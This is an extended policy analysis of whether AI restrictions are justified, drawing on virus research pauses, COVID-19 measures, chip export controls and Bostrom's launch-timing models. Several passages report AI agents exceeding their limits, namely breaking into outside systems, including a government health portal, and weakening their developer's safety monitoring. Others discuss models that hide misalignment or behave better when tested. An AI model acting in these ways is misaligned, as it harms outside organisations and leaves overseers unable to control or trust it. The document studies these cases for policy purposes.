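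The pause was narrow, and scientists could still test naturally occurring viruses, track outbreaks and run computer models. According to an official Q&A from the U.S. Government (2014), work under existing contracts had to stop, but the government only asked scientists with existing grants to pause. The head of a funding agency could grant a written exception if the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Its director later put the number at 21 and said that 10 of them had received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

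Officials planned to end the pause once they had a new policy, which they expected to finish in less than a year. They held two public symposia and commissioned Selgelid's paper and a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages. The advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH removed the pause on 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

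Some scientists used the pause for safer work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the ferret studies, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that his team had been studying mutations in a system without live virus and that he now wanted to test those mutations in the virus itself. Another virologist, Paul Duprex, described colleagues whose experiments had been on hold and who had spent much of their time justifying them.

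#### What replaced the pause

The Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with case-by-case review under eight criteria. One required that no equally effective, less risky method could answer the same question. This criterion reversed the burden of proof in the necessity condition, because the scientist had to show that no safer experiment would work.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that a proposal will always pass the criterion if the scientist asks whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objects that the criterion overlooks other experiments that could serve the same values. An AI developer could exploit the same loophole by defining a research goal so narrowly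 that only its newest model could meet it.

Another criterion required the new pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle, because it rules out creating a threat that would otherwise be very unlikely to exist. Defenders of the research argued that nature would produce such viruses anyway. AI companies argue similarly that a rival will build a dangerous model if they don't. The argument is weaker for AI, because one company's progress can spur its rivals, whereas a laboratory experiment doesn't make wild viruses evolve faster.

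The new system reviewed only four projects in seven years. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the health department's official record, shows that reviewers approved two with changes and refused to fund the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two. Epstein doubts that these four projects were all the relevant research. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either these respondents misunderstood the definition or the system was missing most of the research.

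Some scientists also objected that nobody can know an altered virus's properties before making it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on predictions. A compute cap has the same problem, because it forbids a model before anyone can test it. Amodei's waiting period largely avoids it, since evaluators could examine the finished model before the company used it for research.

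#### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

A stricter restriction followed on 5 May 2025, when the White House executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* called for agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready. It covered work on any infectious agent or toxin if that work could have significant consequences for society. Officials had 120 days to write the policy. NIH announced in June that it would not accept requests for exceptions, unlike in 2014. The security organisation NTI thought parts of the order promising but warned that it put at risk research that protects Americans from biological threats.

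The deadline passed in September 2025 without a policy. Reason (2025) quoted the geneticist Bryce Nickels, a former NIH contractor, who saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and came more than ten months late. It turns the suspension into a lasting ban on federal funding. An independent body reviews borderline projects, normally within 90 days, and the White House must review the policy at least every four years. The earlier suspension continues until agencies issue their own guidance and set up the new reviews. Healthcare Purchasing News reports that the American Society for Microbiology fears the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks.

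All these measures mainly withhold public money. A scientist who doesn't get a grant loses support for an experiment, but the state hasn't forbidden the experiment. Epstein explains that the executive branch can't control privately funded research without statutory authority, and according to the 2026 policy, stopping all of the dangerous work would require further legislation. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a waiting period would have to forbid them to do something with their own money. It would therefore need a stronger justification than the research pause did, even though it might last only 60 days.

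The 2026 policy also exempts purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the rules apply only once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. Waiting until then makes sense for a virus, which is harmless as a computer file until somebody builds it. If a model could escape its developer's control, running it would already be dangerous, so a regulator couldn't wait for a later physical step.

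## How much evidence of danger and of effect is enough

A regulator who restricts a model before it has harmed anyone is predicting both that the model would be dangerous and that the restriction would reduce the danger. Evidence for one prediction isn't evidence for the other. Doctors in 2003 could see that SARS killed people well before anyone could show that quarantine slowed its spread. A waiting period for AI models could run as planned and still protect nobody, either because the models were already safe or because researchers learned nothing in the extra time.

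Childress and colleagues don't put a number on how sure officials must be. It seems reasonable to want more evidence when a measure takes a lot from people or is hard to reverse, and to accept less when waiting would let the harm grow.

### What officials knew early in an epidemic

Toronto's officials began the SARS quarantine without knowing what caused the disease, but they could see patients dying, so their doubts were about how much harm it would do.

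Evidence about COVID-19 came faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome around 11 January 2020, and on 20 January officials confirmed that it passed between people. By the end of the month, researchers had studied the first 425 confirmed patients in Wuhan and estimated that each infected about 2.2 others. The death rate took longer to estimate because nobody knew how many mild cases had gone uncounted. In mid-March, modellers at Imperial College London assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die, and projected some 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. The British government ordered a lockdown a week later.

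That projection described an unlikely outcome, since frightened people stay at home without being told to. But the modellers had based it on counted cases, and anyone could compare it with hospital admissions two weeks later. Waiting that long was a problem, however, because infections were doubling every few days.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue for acting early on AI. Lockdowns and border closures do the most good before a virus has spread too far to contain, which is also when officials know the least. The case for a strong measure can therefore get weaker as the evidence gets better. Kolt and colleagues think the same could be true of AI, because models sometimes gain abilities suddenly and a fault in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it.

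It can be right to act on thin evidence, but the evidence for AI danger is still thin. Epidemiologists in 2020 already knew how infections multiply and could estimate roughly how much harm two weeks of delay would do. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate from an AI model's capabilities how many people it might harm.

### What incidents show about AI

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the evidence consists of smaller events that might form part of one. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its own agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. One OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. ABC News reported two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

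*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that one outside partner had built. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

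In another test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

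These cases are good evidence that models can exceed their limits and harm outsiders nobody meant to involve, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' actions and found no others as severe. Most of those transcripts came from settings where a break-in was unlikely or impossible, while the British test gave the model a hacking task, an internet connection and no safeguards. Rates of 9 in 43 and 4 in hundreds of millions can therefore both be accurate, but neither gives the chance of a serious incident in ordinary use.

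People also disagree about what the incidents reveal. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later retreated from this claim. If misconfiguration explains the incidents, better test environments would solve most of the problem, but if the models were willing to break into systems they had some reason to think were real, the problem would also occur in other settings.

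None of the incidents shows that a model could cause mass deaths. Getting from a break-in at one company to mass deaths would take several more steps, some of which may be much harder than those observed so far.

### A trial that found little

Misuse is easier to study, because researchers can give some people a model and others none. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed all the core tasks. The difference was not significant.

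The result counts against the claim that those models could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory biologist, but too few people finished for the trial to show whether the models were useless or moderately helpful. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers later estimated that the effect on a typical task was somewhere between a moderate reduction in success and more than a doubling.

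It also tested novices, and a model might help a trained biologist more. Models have improved since then, too. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much AI helps people with biological work. Both findings can be true if later models help more or if Anthropic tested different people or tasks.

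The trial is still a useful example for the argument about evidence because it could have come out the other way. A claim of danger deserves more weight when researchers confirm it with a test that could have failed to confirm it.

### What outside reviewers made of one company's evidence

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic tries to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The misalignment part makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also lists ways the argument could fail. Models might recognise that they are being tested and so behave better, and their abilities might change suddenly as the models grow.

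Anthropic had become less confident since its previous report, raising its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.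 Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report.

So METR's conclusion supports critics of restrictions on the models of July 2026, but it is much weaker support for opposing restrictions on the models of 2027. Similarly, an official could reasonably take comfort that H5N1 doesn't spread easily between people, but only until the virus changes.

The evidence on recursive self-improvement follows the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its view on other evidence, including its own tests.

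By November METR was less reassured. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data for this review, but that did not settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that the company withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

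Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. A test can no longer distinguish between models once they all score near the top, and a harder one takes time to build. An outbreak, by contrast, usually becomes easier to study as it grows.

Outside assessment of this kind is also new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot covering agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over four weeks.

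### How far apart the experts are

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are the weakest evidence, although people quote them most. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

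Other groups give much lower numbers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates barely converged after months of debate.

The superforecasters' record may be a reason to favour them, but it is less impressive on AI. Benjamin Todd found in an October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts that they had expected much slower progress than occurred. Experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Being right about the speed of progress doesn't make someone right about extinction, for which no forecaster has a track record.

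These numbers show that many informed people take the danger seriously. They can't be used like the 0.9% in the Imperial College model, which came from data on infections and deaths. If a restriction is worthwhile at a 5% chance of catastrophe but not at 0.4%, there isn't yet evidence that the chance is high enough to justify it.

### Whether to wait for observed harm

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had urged the veto partly because there was little evidence that advanced models had contributed to mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this standard biases policy towards inaction because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the risks.

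Part of the bias comes from companies holding the information. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publicly explaining its cause. Lawyers advise companies against writing down known dangers because the documents may turn up in court. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the academics who might study the risks. For decades, tobacco and fossil fuel companies answered proposals for regulation by calling for more research.

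Another part of the problem would remain even if every company were honest, because some harms are easier to measure than others and a harm that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think that record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. An official who required observed harm would have had no grounds to act before the tenth launch.

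The opposing worry is that governments could justify any restriction if nobody had to show that the threat was real. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI Snake Oil* that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions", and think that governments shouldn't act on speculative estimates. If a lack of incidents never counts as evidence against the danger, and good behaviour in a test may only be deception, no observation would lead a government to lift a restriction.

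Supporters of AI limits can meet this objection by saying beforehand what would change their minds. This is feasible for biology and hacking, where trials and tests have produced evidence on both sides. It is hardest for hidden misalignment, because a safe model and one that conceals its aims may look the same. Researchers can check their methods by deliberately training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the usual tests catch it. Anthropic bases one of its claims on experience with similar adversarial training. If a government can't describe any result that would lead it to end a restriction, it should not use hidden misalignment to justify imposing that restriction.

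Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing evidence with little burden.

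By this distinction, a compute cap and the waiting period are plainly substantive. A licence combines both kinds, because it requires a developer to submit evidence and forbids release until an official accepts it. The paper is therefore a strong argument against using ignorance as an excuse for doing nothing, but it gives only limited support to the three cases.

When he issued the veto, Newsom also asked for expert advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a middle position, advising that evidence should include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries, as well as observed harms. Bommasani had earlier led an article that Casper and colleagues criticise for demanding a high standard of evidence before strong regulation. The report's broader definition is close to the one health officials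 used in March 2020. Under it, a prediction can count as evidence, but whoever makes one must still show how they reached it.

The evidence supports treating the danger as credible but does not support assigning it a particular probability. That is enough for the weak form of the precautionary principle. It does not meet Upshur's standard of "clear and measurable" harm for catastrophe, although the break-ins would meet it for smaller harms.

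### What the COVID-19 measures achieved

In 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, examined whether the pandemic restrictions had worked. *COVID-19: Examining the Effectiveness of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* drew on reviews of six kinds of measure: masks, distancing and lockdowns, testing and tracing, border controls, changes to indoor environments such as ventilation, and public communication. It also included case studies of Hong Kong, New Zealand and South Korea.

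Good trials were rare. The review of masks used 75 studies, of which four were randomised. The reviewers found a critical risk of bias in at least one respect in 91% of the rest, often because a study couldn't separate the effect of masks from that of other measures in force at the time. The evidence on distancing was almost entirely observational, and no government had relied on a single distancing measure in any setting.

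The reviewers handled this by keeping the weaker studies, grading their faults and checking whether the results agreed in direction. Of 18 studies of mask mandates, 16 found that the mandates reduced infection. Among distancing measures, the stricter ones, such as stay-at-home orders and limits on gatherings, appeared to work best. The Royal Society was most confident about combinations of measures. It found clear evidence that strict packages had reduced transmission in some countries, generally with more effect when case numbers were still low. It did not assess their economic costs or social harms.

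Counting studies that agree can mislead if they share a flaw. Governments tended to lock down when cases were surging, which is also when people became more careful on their own, so a study might credit lockdowns with the effects of voluntary caution. *Did Lockdowns Work?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2023) selected studies differently and looked at deaths rather than infections. It estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% compared with the mildest policies. Other researchers have sharply criticised its choice of studies. A fair reading is that reducing contact reduced infection, but the share due to legal compulsion remains uncertain.

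COVID-19 researchers could compare hundreds of countries and regions with different rules and daily case counts, but they still struggled to isolate the effect of any one measure. AI has only a handful of frontier developers and no agreed outcome to count, and no jurisdiction has tried any of the three cases. Demanding direct proof that a single AI restriction works would be unreasonable, since many COVID-19 measures could not have met that standard either. But those measures relied on a well-understood mechanism, which is that a virus can't pass between people who don't meet. An AI restriction needs an equally clear account of how it would reduce harm, and some evidence that the steps in that account are real.

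### What chip controls have done

The American effort to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing to a trial of limiting AI through hardware. The United States began restricting sales in October 2022 and has since revised the rules several times. Because the main aims were military and strategic, the controls provide evidence on whether chip limits slow developers, but not on whether slower developers are safer.

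Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had been the ban on advanced chips, never money. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres. Both companies would benefit from looser rules and may exaggerate the effect, but it is believable that the controls hinder them.

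Those foreign data centres were a large gap in the controls, because a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips abroad without importing any. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule is too recent to have shown any effect.

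Evidence on smuggling is also incomplete. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. Such a wide range shows that little is known about where the chips went.

Developers can also make up for missing hardware with distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese companies have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

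The gap between downloadable and closed models is fairly small. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In early December 2026 the leading downloadable model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and it still trailed the best American models. Comparisons of released models understate the gap, because Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models that they haven't released.

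Nobody can say how advanced Chinese developers would be without the controls, so the small gap doesn't prove that the controls failed. The controls seem to have delayed capable competitors without stopping them. A measure that only delays can still be worthwhile if someone uses the time gained.

### Would a waiting period work?

Amodei's rule would work by giving people time to find problems in a new model before it helps to build the next. No one has tested this directly, but recent investigations give some idea of how long such work takes. Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026. METR's light review of the misalignment section followed 67 days later, and its more thorough review of automated research took 83 days. Anthropic's analysis of the British hacking test came out 80 days after the institute's report.

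All three would have missed a 60-day deadline but met a 90-day one. This is based on publication dates, and a team with a legal deadline might work faster. Even so, the dates suggest that 60 days is too short for outsiders to reach a considered view and that 90 days leaves little time to act on it.

Some problems surfaced much more slowly. The fourth of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January, and the company identified it in August. Once it began looking hard, it needed only weeks to search hundreds of millions of transcripts. A waiting period would help most if the law specified who must search and for what.

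The trigger is another weakness, because even METR could say only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed a threshold. Companies and regulators would probably argue over whether each important model had crossed one.

A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up much of a three-month lead over downloadable models, but a smaller share of the lead that the unreleased models represent. If every new model triggered another wait, the lost time would add up. The waiting period probably meets the effectiveness condition as a way to find faults if it lasts closer to 90 days than 60 and evaluators have access from the start. However, the claim that finding them would prevent a catastrophe is based only on reasoning.

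### Would a licence work?

Licensing depends on good tests, and the tests for dangerous skills are good enough to be useful. The British institute discovered how Mythos 5 behaved by giving it a hacking task, and a regulator could refuse to approve a model that did the same with its normal safeguards on. But the most rigorous methods may be too slow. Hong and colleagues published their tests of mid-2025 models in February 2026, after developers had released newer ones. A regulator would have to rely on quicker, less certain tests, as officials do early in an outbreak.

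The case for government approval is much weaker for hidden misalignment. If METR doubts that one of the most forthcoming companies could detect a higher risk in its own models, a government office with less access is unlikely to do better, so critics are right that the public would learn little from the office's approval.

Downloadable models limit what a national licence can achieve against misuse. If an American regulator blocks a model because it is too good at hacking, and a foreign developer publishes the weights of a similar one some months later, the block has only delayed criminals. The delay still has some value, because defenders could use it to repair software. Moonshot's experience suggests that developers outside the United States can reduce such dangers if they want to. The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on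 a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the new model was still far more dangerous than the one it replaced, even with the safeguard.

By holding back a dangerous model, a licence would slow imitators as well as the developer's customers. Imitators distil a model by collecting its outputs, which they can't easily do before its release. The waiting period lacks this advantage because Amodei's rule lets a company sell the model immediately.

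A licence would probably delay the misuse of abilities that tests can detect. There is no good evidence that a licence would stop a misaligned model, and it wouldn't apply to accidents inside a company before release.

### Would a compute cap work?

Experience with chip controls supports the first step in the argument for a cap, since developers with less hardware seem to progress more slowly. It also shows how they would try to evade a cap. An international cap would counter some of those methods better than export controls do. Renting chips abroad wouldn't help a developer if the same limit applied there, and distillation would gradually yield less if nobody could train stronger models to copy, though developers could still distill existing models that exceed the cap.

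Smuggled chips would matter much more. Grunewald and Fist's low estimate is that 10,000 chips reached China illegally in one year. If those were H100s in one place, running at full speed, they would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in about 28 hours, though at realistic speeds it might take a few days. A cap at that level could work only if very little of the smuggling that export controls have failed to prevent continued.

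Smuggling on that scale happened while the Chinese government had no interest in stopping it. Under a treaty that China had signed and wanted to keep, its inspectors would also look for the chips, and a cluster of 10,000 chips uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on whether governments want it to succeed. One government imposed the export controls on another, so their record is weak evidence of how well a cap that both governments wanted would work.

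Even if everyone obeyed a cap on the size of training runs, it would limit danger only to the extent that larger runs are more dangerous. Casper and colleagues argue that compute thresholds may be the only practical proxy for danger until governments can evaluate models well, but they accept that a prohibition needs a careful comparison of costs and benefits and criteria that officials can change. The draft treaty also limits research into better algorithms, but there is no evidence on whether governments could enforce a ban on ideas that fit on a few pages.

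A cap that only the United States adopted would fail the effectiveness condition, because developers elsewhere are only months behind and would continue. A verified international cap would probably slow the growth of the largest models. Its supporters have not yet shown that the verification would work, and the case for it rests mostly on reasoning until someone tests parts of it on real data centres.

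## Weighing the risk averted against the benefits delayed

A restriction can work as planned and still do too much harm. The proportionality condition requires officials to compare the harm a measure would probably prevent with the harm it would cause and the liberties it would infringe. In Toronto, the burden of quarantine fell mostly on the roughly 30,000 people officials had asked to stay at home. An AI restriction would directly burden developers and researchers, but it might do the most harm to people nobody can identify, such as a patient who dies because a model that would have found a treatment was released a year late.

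Drug regulators also have to weigh harms averted against benefits delayed. If they approve a harmful drug, doctors can count the victims, but nobody can identify the people who died because a good drug came too late. Those deaths still count in a proportionality test. Nobody knows how many lives future AI would save, or how much a given restriction would reduce the chance of catastrophe, so any comparison rests on assumed numbers. The comparison is still worth making because it shows which assumptions most affect the result.

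### Bostrom's simplest rule

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known partly for warning that AI could cause human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it is also dangerous to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to risky surgery for a heart disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He rejects some writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette stays safe.

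His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose people would live L₀ more years on average without it and L₁ more years with it, and that a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Their life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − x) × L₁, so launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, or x < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years and L₁ at 1,400. Since 40/1,400 is about 0.029, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%.

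The 40 years is a life expectancy at birth of about 73 minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. This is crude, but an error of a few years barely changes the result. For the 1,400 years, Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would stop people from ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. About 0.05% to 0.08% of them die each year, and dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives roughly 1,400.

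The result depends almost entirely on this second number. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. If it added only four years, the limit would be 9%. Someone applying the rule would therefore accept a very high risk only if they already believed that superintelligence would more or less end ageing for nearly everyone.

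Longer lives matter more to this kind of argument than faster economic growth. Bostrom cites the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who point out that extra income is worth less as people get richer, while extra years of life remain valuable. In a later model by Jones, the extinction risk worth accepting for growth depends heavily on how fast the value of extra income falls. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also reduces deaths.

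### When waiting makes AI safer

Developers don't have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's next model lets them wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting costs every living person a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes (1 in 40). It also cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction g. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the second effect saves more people than the first one kills, and that stops being true when the risk has fallen to:

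p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is −ln(1 − g), the continuous version of the yearly improvement. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19%. Someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait about nine years for it to fall that far. Someone who starts at 5% should launch at once. The formula gives these waits for other starting points:

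| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

A long delay before launch makes sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it falls very quickly, the safety work is soon finished, so both cases favour an early launch.

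Bostrom then adds complications. If people care 3% less about each successive year, centuries of extra life become less attractive, and the wait in the 20% case with 10% progress grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait disappears. Aversion to gambling with one's life makes the wait longer again.

The most elaborate models divide time into two phases. In the first, nobody can build the dangerous system yet, so safety researchers have to study weaker ones. In the second, the system exists, but its developers haven't deployed it widely. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest at the start of the second phase, perhaps for some weeks or months, because researchers can test the real system and get its help. He expects progress to stay fairly quick for about another year, then slow as the easier problems run out. Under a wide range of assumptions,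 the best pause in the second phase lasts months or a small number of years, and it is often best to hurry through the first phase.

In one version of Bostrom's model, the developer doesn't know how risky the system is and has to run tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch soon after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, rather than waiting a fixed time. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then deploy it slowly.

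These models assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but implies that about 205 million people will die next year. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page they keep up to date with UN data, put the number at 63 million for 2025, or 0.77% of the population. It is lower because most living people are young. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short wait by a factor of about three. With 0.77% in the same formula, the acceptable risk at 10% yearly progress falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait in the 20% case grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, since the people alive today would grow older during it. Bostrom's fuller models start from the same 2.5%, so their pauses are probably too short as well.

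### What critics say about the gamble

Bostrom mentions in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the chance of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of people who die at the launch. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper for discussion, applied this reading to a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the launch, so the simple rule would favor the launch.

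Bostrom replied that he meant the rule to show only that life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it ignores much else that matters. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match, and that the killing would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

Anyone who makes the first reply concedes the main point, that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to justify an action. The second is less useful to a government deciding whether to step in. A state has a duty to protect people from dangers that companies create, so it can't treat a launch as something that merely happens.

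The commenter also noted that if the danger starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the optimal launch date under the timing model still carries a 32% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom told readers that he had picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that even a dangerous launch could raise life expectancy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life. He has no survey to support this, but many people plausibly want their children to grow up, or humanity to survive, more than they want to live for centuries. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but he expects it to roughly cancel out because the young also want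 their parents and grandparents to live to see the benefits.

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree to superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. This objection exposes a flaw in the surgery comparison. A heart patient can refuse the operation, and only the patient dies if it fails, but nobody could opt out of a failed superintelligence launch. The comparison's moral force comes from bedside ethics, which public health writers stopped applying to policies that affect whole populations.

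He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. But his abstract presents the surgery comparison as correct without adding that it holds only if only people alive today count, so a policymaker who read only the abstract could easily miss that condition.

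### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, in which an outcome is good or bad only because of what it does to particular people, and he deliberately counts only those already alive. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills some eight billion people, and the absence of future generations does not make it worse.

*Bontly on harm and the nonidentity problem* discusses a well-known test of such views by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community can choose a safe energy policy or a risky one that raises living standards slightly for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe. The choice would affect who meets whom and which children they have. After two hundred years, the victims might be people who would never have existed under the safe policy. If their lives were still worth living, the risky policy made none of them worse off, yet most people think it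 was wrong. Extinction makes the problem worse because it leaves no future people to be worse off.

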